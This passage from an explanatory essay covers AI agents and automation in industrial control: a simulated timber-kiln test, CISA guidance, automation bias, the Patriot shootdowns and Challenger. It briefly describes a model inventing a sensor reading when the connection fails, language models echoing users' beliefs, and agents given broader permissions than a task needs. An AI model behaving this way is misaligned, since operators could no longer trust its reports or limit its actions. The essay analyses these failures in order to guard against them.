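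If the connection to the sensor fails, the model may make up a reading, because it generates likely text whether or not it has a measurement. An invented 64.8% looks just like a real one. Engineers can make the reading tool return an explicit error and the writing tool reject any change unless the controller has supplied a recent measurement.

An agent can also respond differently to the same reading, because developers usually build some randomness into a model's output. Suppose it responds correctly 99 times in 100 and each response is independent of the others:

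- Chance of passing 20 trials in a row: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%
- Decisions in a day, at one every ten minutes: 144
- Chance of at least one mistake in a day: 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 76%

An agent that will probably make a mistake on its first day could easily pass a short test. Reducing the randomness in the model's output makes its answers to identical inputs more consistent. But readings of 65.2% and 65.3% are different inputs, so engineers would still have to check that the agent responds sensibly to both.

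A delay of a few seconds in a language model's response hardly matters in a kiln that takes days to dry a batch, but it could be dangerous in a vessel whose pressure rises by 2 pounds per square inch every second. If the model took 15 seconds to respond, the pressure would by then be 30 pounds per square inch higher than the reading it was using.

Excessive permissions can make any of these mistakes worse. This agent needs only to read the humidity and change one set point. If engineers give it a general tool for writing to the controller, a mistaken request could also change the steam valve or the alarm limits. A prompt telling the model to leave those alone is weak protection because the model may not follow it. Ordinary code in the tool can enforce the restriction by accepting only certain settings and values.

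That code should also limit the total change over time. An agent that may lower the humidity by only two percentage points per request can still lower it by 20 points in ten requests. MCAS's repeated movements added up similarly on the Lion Air flight.

### The drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

The Swedish research institute RISE tested agents on a simulated timber kiln. According to the trade publication etn.se, the agents monitored the kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. During the test, a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models identified the fault, and the wood was damaged without any alarm going off.

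Limiting an agent's actions does little to protect against this kind of failure, because the damage can happen while the agent does nothing. The agents were supposed to notice that something was wrong, and anyone relying on them would have taken the lack of an alarm to mean the kiln was working properly.

A control loop can hide a drifting sensor. Suppose the humidity set point is 70% and the sensor's error grows by half a percentage point an hour, so that it reads higher and higher. Each time the reading rises above 70%, the controller opens the vents slightly and brings it back down:

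| Hours since the drift began | Reading on the screen | Sensor error in percentage points | Actual humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 8 | 70% | 4 | 66% |
| 16 | 70% | 8 | 62% |
| 24 | 70% | 12 | 58% |

The reading looks perfect throughout, but the air becomes so dry that the surface of the boards may dry too quickly and crack. An operator or an agent could find the fault only from other evidence, such as a second sensor, vents open unusually far, or boards losing weight too fast.

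Joakim Eriksson, who built RISE's simulator, said that an agent is only as good as what its tools allow it to see, and "exactly as dangerous as its tools let it act". If the tools in the experiment supplied only the faulty humidity reading, a better model might not have found the drift either. If they also supplied the vent positions or a second reading, the models missed evidence they had. The article gives no details of the models, the number of runs or the data the agents received.

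It also doesn't compare the agents with a human operator or a conventional alarm for sensor drift. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on an agent alone to notice a bad sensor, but it can't show how often agents would miss one in a real plant. A more informative test would vary the information the models receive. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) does this with a simulated heating and ventilation system, giving language models data on several simultaneous faults and comparing different ways of presenting it.

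RISE is working on ways to attach more context to industrial data, including what a sensor measures, where it is, its unit and its reasonable values. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. The added information should reduce mistakes about units and context. It would help less with a drifting sensor like the one in the earlier example, because 70% is a reasonable humidity for the kiln.

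The experiment is part of OTTO, a RISE project with industrial companies and technology suppliers, funded by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Vinnova's summary, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), lists a budget of 11.82 million kronor and an end date of April 2029. The project plans to test its methods in real pilot environments, which could provide better evidence than the simulated kiln.

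### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

CISA and its partner agencies concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reasoned that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that a language model can give operators plausible but false information.

The guidance names ten risks. Four concern the AI itself: poor training data, unreliable output, decisions that are hard to explain, and model drift, in which the model becomes less accurate as the plant's process diverges from its training data. Another four arise when a plant adopts AI: greater complexity, incompatible equipment, cyberattacks, and trouble meeting regulations. The other two concern operators, who may face too many false alarms, or may come to depend on the AI, overlook problems it misses, and lose the skill to run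 the plant by hand.

False alarms can greatly outnumber real ones even when a detector seems accurate, so the guidance asks plant owners to compare them with how often real faults occur. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 hours, and an AI detector catches 95% of faults but raises a false alarm in 2% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours:

- Hours with a fault: 10, of which it detects 9.5 on average
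- Hours without a fault: 9,990, with about 200 false alarms
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 4.5%

An operator who checked every alarm would find nothing wrong in about 95 of every 100 cases. A plant might accept that if each check took a few seconds, but not if each one stopped production.

The agencies also set out conditions for using AI in a plant, including these:

- Limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decisions.
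- Return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls below set standards of performance and safety.
- Send data out of the plant network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network.
- Test the system away from production first, and include real hardware as it matures.
- Record the AI's inputs and outputs, and make its actions distinguishable from those of people and other machines.
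- Train operators to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

The last condition is the most useful if a humidity sensor drifts, because a technician with a separate instrument could detect the error. Human approval alone would help less, because a person who saw only the false reading could approve the wrong setting even without automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite conflicting evidence.

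Keeping language models away from safety decisions also requires a plant's managers to know which decisions affect safety, so a hazard analysis has to come first. The managers at Reactor 6 did not know how dangerous the sugar could be. They could have let an agent adjust the temperature and pressure targets and still believed that they were following the guidance.

The guidance contains a fictional assessment that shows how easily a company can overlook a hazard. In it, a company considers using AI to predict 30 days ahead when an industrial generator will fail, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the assessment lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. The AI could also fail to predict a breakdown, which might be more dangerous if staff relied on its warnings and reduced their own inspections.

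This guidance is voluntary, so plant owners can ignore it, but it gives them a sensible place to start, which is to ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.

### Controller code written by a language model

Engineers can also use a language model to write a program for a controller, then test the program and install it. The installed program runs without the model. It is easier to check than an agent that chooses new actions while the plant is operating, because engineers can read it before it runs and it follows the same instructions every time.

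But a program can do exactly what an engineer requested and still be dangerous. Suppose the sawmill's engineer asks for code that stops the kiln's fan while the door is open. The model writes a program that runs the fan whenever the main switch is on and the door is closed. The engineer opens the door in a simulation, and the fan stops as it should. The program has at least two dangerous features that this test would miss:

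- The fan starts again as soon as the door closes, even if a worker is still inside the kiln.
- If the door sensor sends a signal only when the door is open, a broken wire makes an open door look closed, and the fan can run.

Both faults come from requirements errors, because the request didn't say how the fan should restart or what should happen if a wire broke. The code would still compile into a form the controller could run. An engineer who knew the kiln would want the fan to stay off until someone had checked inside and pressed a restart button, and would wire the sensor so that a lost signal stopped the fan.

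The reported accuracy of AI-written controller code depends on what the researchers counted as correct. Code can compile but fail its tests, or pass them and still cause a machine to injure someone. Tests written by the same model that wrote the code are a weak check, because the model may omit the same conditions from both.

Human review can find omissions like these, but the reviewer needs to understand the machine as well as the code, and to look beyond the changed lines. The counter that failed at Yakima would have looked harmless to a reviewer who did not know how another part of the program used it.

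Language models can write simpler programs that are easier to review. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* describes Argos, a system in which several agents write, check and refine readable rules for detecting anomalies in cloud systems. Argos performed well on public and industrial data. An engineer could inspect a similar rule for a kiln, such as one that raises an alarm if the vents keep opening but the humidity reading stays the same. A mistake in the rule could cause a false or missed alarm, but it would not move the vents.

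CISA expects equipment suppliers to offer more devices with AI that can engineer and modify controls. When AI changes the control logic of a running plant, CISA and its partner agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that give a person a chance to intervene. Without these safeguards, the new code could start controlling the machine before anyone had reviewed it.

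### Agents as advisers and coordinators

The case for agents is strongest when the hard part of a job is gathering information. An engineer investigating a faulty pump may need its manual, repair history, live readings and the production schedule, which are all kept in different systems. An agent could collect these and suggest what to inspect first. If the suggestion is wrong, the engineer can find that out by inspecting the pump before changing anything.

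*Agentic Industrial AI*, a brochure from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes great potential in agents that optimise production and in machines that operators can talk to in ordinary language. It also stresses that industrial settings have their own requirements for safety, security and reliability. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) points out that industrial controls increasingly have to adapt to changing tasks, which suits agents better than fixed programs.

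Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that advice can still cause harm if a person follows a wrong recommendation. The German research centre DESY is developing an assistant for control-system operators that addresses this problem. DESY's *AI for Control Systems* describes how the assistant draws on manuals, staff experience and live data, then checks its suggested steps against fixed rules. Where possible, it also tries them on a digital twin, a computer model of the equipment. These checks can catch a forbidden or clearly harmful step before an operator sees it, but they may miss an error if the digital twin uses the same faulty sensor reading as the assistant.

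Researchers are still building the tests needed to compare these systems. Jobs and colleagues found no standard benchmark for agents in industrial control, so they created one with five categories of difficulty, based on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks. *AssetOpsBench* covers tasks closer to those in a real plant, including monitoring equipment and planning maintenance. A good score on either would show that an agent can plan or coordinate tasks, but operators would still need to test it with their plant's own equipment and faults.

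Production use is still limited, and announcements can make it look more advanced than it is. On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said they would develop agents for industrial plants, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The first uses will be cybersecurity, saving energy and monitoring control systems. The project builds on Schneider's work with CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer, but the system CMPC has used for three years is an older monitoring product without the new agents.

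The three companies say that staff will remain in control of critical decisions and that the agents will "recommend or initiate corrective actions". A plant manager considering the product would need to know which actions the agents can initiate without approval, and what each could do to the equipment if the agent misread the situation.

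## Why the people watching the machine miss its errors

People are bad at noticing errors in a system that is usually right. Suppliers of industrial AI agents often promise that staff will stay in control of critical decisions, but this protects a plant only if the staff notice when the software is wrong.

Suppose a system makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 decisions, and an operator has to approve each decision. Harm follows only when the operator misses the error:

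- If the operator catches 90% of errors: 1/1,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000 decisions
- If the operator catches 50% of errors: 1/1,000 × 50% = 1 in 2,000 decisions

If overreliance causes operators to catch only half of the software's errors instead of 90%, harm becomes five times as frequent with the same software. Better software may not help. A new version might err once in 5,000 decisions instead of once in 1,000, but if operators trust it so much that they catch half its errors instead of 90%, harm still follows once in 10,000 decisions.

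### Watching a system that is usually right

Psychologists call reduced monitoring of an automated system "complacency", but effort alone does not prevent it. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. In the example above, an operator who approved 40 decisions a shift would meet an error about once in 25 shifts.

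Some employers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect rare faults instead, though someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as with the drifting humidity sensor in the kiln, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

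Busy operators miss errors for a different reason. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Uber's test drivers, for example, had to record events as well as watch the road. Giving a bored operator something else to do can therefore make the monitoring worse.

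### Following wrong advice and trusting silence

Automation bias leads people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission).

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the effect of an automated aid in a basic flight simulator. They divided 80 student volunteers into two groups, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half flew with the aid and half relied on their instruments alone. A report titled *Automation* gives these results for what appears to be the same experiment:

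| Accuracy | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Across all events | 88.67% | 83.68% |
| On the six events where the aid was in error | 65% | 97% |

Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the aided group's accuracy as 59% instead of 65%, which would make the effect larger. Even at 65%, volunteers with the aid went wrong on 35% of the six events, nearly 12 times as often as those without it. The events were not hard, since the unaided group handled almost all of them.

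The aid still improved accuracy overall, so a company that looked only at the average would have reason to buy it. That could be the right choice if every mistake were equally harmful, but not if one of the six events could crash the aircraft. The aid was about 88% reliable, and the people using it were almost exactly as accurate, so they added little protection.

Few companies would put an aid that was wrong 12% of the time in an aircraft. Students in a simple simulator may also behave differently from professionals, though Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

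Wrong advice can do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did when a system failed for the first time after working correctly many times. One likely reason is that people notice when advice they expect does not appear, and then make their own decision. A missing warning is more dangerous than missing advice, because silence from a warning system normally means that all is well.

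Language models may make errors of commission more likely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that these models can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. The models also tend to agree with what a user already believes. An engineer who suspects a faulty pump might describe the symptoms to an assistant, get the same diagnosis back and mistake it for a second opinion.

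Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number involving overreliance rose as AI spread, and these cases remained a substantial share of the total. This suggests a lasting problem, but incident reports do not show how often people overrely on AI, because nobody counts the times they do so without harm.

### Losing the skill and the time to take over

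An operator can notice a fault and still be unable to deal with it. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. This skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner. When the process behaves strangely, the operator may not know whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last adjustment.

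Operators need skill in manual control most in an emergency, because people usually take over when something has gone wrong and the normal actions may not work. Early automated plants had staff who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would not have that experience. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connected this with the importance of skill to operators, since skilled operators know that they can take over if necessary.

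Taking over also requires knowing what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to respond to a sudden alarm can act only on what is immediately visible. At Tempe, Uber's system sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react.

Bainbridge concludes that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She also argues that if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, no person can check in real time that each decision is right.

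### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system has software that identifies targets and a crew that can decide whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. These errors were unrelated to the clock error at Dhahran in 1991.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which describes this sequence:

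1. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado. The computer compared its flight with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.
2. The system sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
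3. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered general threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

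The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but "autonomous" here means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

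A separate US Central Command investigation found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reports that a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, on 2 April, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Military investigators attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database. Separately, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that was tracking his aircraft, disabling the battery but injuring no one.

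The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported early suspicion of the Patriot's automated engagement mode, in which the radar may lock onto a target without an operator. The British inquiry established that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. But they were responding to a threat the computer had identified, and they had little means of checking whether it was real.

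The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times in total. If there were two million such observations, misclassifying one in a million would produce two errors on average.

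The Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control. It also recommended repairing the encrypted identification system, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and improving the links between air-defence systems.

Greater control helps operators only if they have those links. The Tornado's crew had no way to correct the computer's mistake, and the battery took their aircraft's failure to identify itself as confirmation that the computer was right. A more sceptical Patriot crew might have waited a little longer, but they would have had almost nothing else to consult.

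Waiting is also dangerous when the missile is real. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. A slower procedure might have saved the Tornado but let one of those missiles through.

### AI as a second checker

The roles can also be reversed, with a person doing the work and an AI looking for anything the person missed. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre AI can improve safety in this role because, unlike people, it does not get tired or used to a hazard.

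Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. Its developers judged current models unsafe for deployment because none passed 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour replies that what matters is how many hazards the person and the AI both miss. If a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI catches 70%, and their errors are independent, both will miss 20% × 30% = 6%. The result changes if the errors are related or the person works differently because of the AI:

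| How they work | Hazards missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The person works alone | 20 |
| The person stays as careful, and the errors are independent | 6 |
| The person catches only 50%, and the errors are independent | 15 |
| The AI misses every hazard that the person misses | 20 |
| The person considers only what the AI has flagged | At least 30 |

If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, the person's detection rate could fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair missed as many hazards as the person had missed alone. Radpour's argument would therefore still hold if people became considerably more careless. But overreliance also makes the errors less independent. A person who stops looking wherever the AI has flagged nothing will miss the same hazards that the AI missed.

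Radpour recognises this danger and calls correlated errors the worst case. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, though it cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That result supports using people and AI together, but does not show whether their errors were independent.

In a 2023 study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, so the clinicians would have done even better if they had been able to ignore the AI's bad advice.

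Radpour is less convincing on false alarms, which the paper treats as an inconvenience compared with missed hazards. This may be fair in a laboratory where an alarm only makes a researcher stop and look. But the Tornado's crew died because the response to a false alarm was to fire a missile. False alarms can also teach people to ignore an AI's warnings, and the AI then loses its value as a second checker.

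Using both a person and an AI is safest when the person finishes the check before seeing the AI's answer, and when either can stop the machine but both are needed to start it. The AI also needs its own source of information, so that one faulty sensor cannot mislead both.

### Which remedies work

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. People can question a recommendation, but when the system gives no alert, they have no cue to start checking. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error, so adding a second operator is not enough if both rely on the same display.

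Reminding people of their responsibility may do little. BrainFacts describes research on a hiring tool in which telling users that the final decision was theirs made no difference. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did help. A plant could show an operator the temperature, pressure and valve position behind a recommendation, so that the operator could check the recommendation against them.

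Trainers can also insert faults. In a simulator, operators can practise rare emergencies this way without danger, although trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than a fixed response to each fault. She thinks it would be a mistake to make a working computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

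Another remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents the machine's answer from influencing theirs, but it takes time. At two minutes each, 200 decisions would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full shift. Checking a random tenth would take 40 minutes but give much less protection. If an operator catches 90% of errors in that tenth and 50% in the rest:

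- Share of errors caught: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%
- Frequency of harm: 1/1,000 × 46%, or about 1 in 2,200 decisions

This is barely better than the 1 in 2,000 without the independent checks. The sample would still be useful for measuring how often the person and the machine disagree, but a manager could use the time better by requiring independent judgement for the most dangerous decisions.

Displaying the system's uncertainty could help people decide where to look. Ibrahim and colleagues report that uncertainty indicators affect how much people rely on AI, but that reliable estimates are harder to obtain for language models than for earlier predictive systems. A poor estimate can make matters worse by drawing attention away from wrong outputs that the system rates as certain. The classifier that labeled a plastic sheet a vehicle with a score of 97.6% would have given an operator no reason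 to check.

Restoring lost manual skill takes regular practice, which none of these remedies provides. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach them how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, more expensive one. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work.

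## Why managers approve systems they cannot examine

While an operator who trusts a machine too much may miss an error during a shift, a manager who does so can install the same error on every machine and remove the people and devices that might have caught it. The decision to deploy is therefore a separate point of failure. Approving a system without enough evidence is a mistake even if no accident follows, and a lucky outcome makes managers more likely to approve the next system the same way.

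Managers at the Therac-25's maker, at Boeing and at Uber all approved systems on too little evidence. To most managers, software is a black box, meaning that they can see what goes in and what comes out but can't examine how one leads to the other. They have to rely instead on things such as a demonstration, a clean record, the supplier's figures or a summary from their staff.

### Two estimates of the same risk

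The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

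At the failure rate managers estimated, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The range safety officer based his estimate on the history of rocket flights, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the early flights of new designs and estimated about 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

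NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The shuttle's later record favours the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired them in 2011. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights depends heavily on whose estimate is right:

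- At 1 in 100 per flight: about 39%
- At 1 in 100,000 per flight: less than one in a million

Feynman suggested that the managers gave their figure either to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or because they sincerely believed it, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Only sincere belief would count as overreliance, but the astronauts faced the same danger in both cases.

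### When a clean record hides a warning

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The 24 before it had all returned, and officials treated that as evidence of safety. But such a record was likely under either estimate:

- At 1 in 100 per flight: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%
- At 1 in 100,000 per flight: 0.99999²⁴ ≈ 99.98%

The condition of the returned boosters was much more informative than the number of safe returns, which could not settle the argument. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them. On one, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a cut had to be a full radius deep before the ring failed, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

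Feynman explained the mistake with a bridge. Engineers may build one to bear three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

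Officials also had a mathematical model that predicted the erosion. It relied on a curve fitted to test data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore have been unsurprising, even if everything else in the model had been right.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. It can be broken into steps:

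1. A flight produces damage that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers study the damage and find a reason to accept it.
3. The next flight succeeds, which seems to confirm their reasoning.
4. People now compare new damage with the damage they have already accepted, and no longer with the original design.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules, and that engineers as well as managers had come to accept the O-ring erosion. Feynman put more weight on the gap between the two groups' estimates of risk. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer could accept one more flight with worn O-rings and still think the shuttle as a whole had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Better communication would narrow the gap Feynman described, but the shared acceptance Vaughan found calls for outsiders who still compare the machine with its original design.

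NASA originally allowed a space shuttle main engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. It later applied the rule to separate parts, and cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. Officials then set the limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest time anyone had found a crack, though some blades had in fact cracked sooner. Others argued for counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

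Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he worried that the standard had changed after the engines failed to meet it. He blamed the launch schedule, which didn't give engineers enough time to solve problems and meet the original standard.

Managers' standards for software can slip gradually. Suppose a factory requires engineers to investigate each time an operator has to override its new control system. After 30 overrides without an injury, the manager decides to count only those that stop production. The number of reported problems falls, although the software has not changed. Hospitals similarly treated the Therac-20's blown fuses as a nuisance rather than as evidence of a software problem.

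### How doubts fade on the way to the top

Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

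The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose figure was more than 300 times lower than theirs. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in temperatures below 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

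Warnings about a system can weaken as they pass up through an organisation, even when nobody hides anything. For example, an engineer might report that a vehicle's vision system missed 3 of 40 people in heavy rain, and that nobody has tested it in snow. Her manager might summarise this as good performance with some limits in bad weather, and the director might then read that the system is ready, with minor limitations. Each summary is defensible, but the director never learns the failure rate or that the system is untested in snow.

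### Demonstrations and suppliers' figures

A demonstration shows that a system can do a job, but it gives little evidence of how often the system fails, especially if the supplier chose and rehearsed the task. Some tests of AI systems have a similar bias. Under a measure called pass@10, a system gets ten attempts at a task and passes if any one of them works, whereas a controller in a plant gets one attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, the system scores 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

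*Be right* (2026), an essay about AI agents that write software, criticises pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, because the other nine may be wrong in subtle but important ways. It calls for tests that measure how serious each failure is. Suppose two programs each fill an acid tank correctly in 98 of 100 trials. One fails by stopping too early, and the other by overfilling the tank. A manager comparing brochures that list only the success rate would not know which program could hurt someone.

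Buyers often have to use the supplier's estimate because nobody else has the data. NASA was the supplier when it provided reliability figures for a study of the danger of using plutonium to power spacecraft carried by the shuttle. Its claim that success was "necessarily" almost certain comes from what it provided for that study. Anyone who accepted a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate was 1 in 100 would have underestimated the chance of losing a shuttle with plutonium on board by a factor of 1,000.

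AECL claimed to have made the Therac-25 at least 100,000 times safer, which misled hospital staff. Even an honest supplier may measure its system under easier conditions than the buyer's. For example, a vision system's error rate measured in clean, well-lit warehouses does not apply to a dusty sawmill.

Asking a chatbot for a second estimate may not help. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models forecasting share returns extended past trends too far, were too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. Share returns are very different from accidents, but a manager who gives a chatbot a year of accident-free reports would be wise to expect the same errors.

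### Savings every year, an accident once a century

The benefits of a new system usually appear in the accounts within months, while the risk may not appear at all. Suppose software saves a plant £300,000 a year but adds a 1% annual chance of an accident that would cost £50 million:

- Average cost of the added risk: 1% × £50 million = £500,000 a year
- Average result after the savings: a loss of £200,000 a year
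- Chance of no such accident in five years: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

The system is a bad investment even without counting the injuries. Yet in 95 of 100 such plants, the manager could report £1.5 million in savings and no accidents after five years, and anyone who had argued against the purchase would look wrong. Uber's decision to use one operator per car was similar, because the company could easily count the extra cars on the road but not the protection it had lost.

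The people who approve a system may also not be the ones it can hurt. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study warns that even a well-understood risk can persist when responsibility is spread too widely or lies with people who do not bear the harm.

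### The expectation that someone can patch it

A manager may approve a system with known faults, expecting the supplier to fix them later. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay by Boyd Kane, argues that this expectation comes from experience with ordinary software. People have learned that bugs can do great harm, but also that a programmer can find a bug in the code and fix it for good. Kane thinks the second lesson is badly misleading when applied to AI.

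A language model's bad behaviour usually comes from its training data, and engineers can seldom trace it to particular examples. FineWeb, a popular collection of training text, has about 11.25 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Developers therefore retrain the model with more or different data and test whether the behaviour has stopped. If the behaviour does not appear, they know only that the prompts they tried did not produce it.

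Kane admits to simplifying, and ordinary software is harder to fix than the comparison suggests, as AECL's repairs to the Therac-25 showed. But a promise to fix problems after installation is worth less if the fault lies in what the component has learned. The supplier may need weeks to collect data and retrain, and cannot guarantee that retraining will work. Until the fault is fixed, the manager has to be able to run the machine safely without the component or stop it.

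### The Post Office and Horizon

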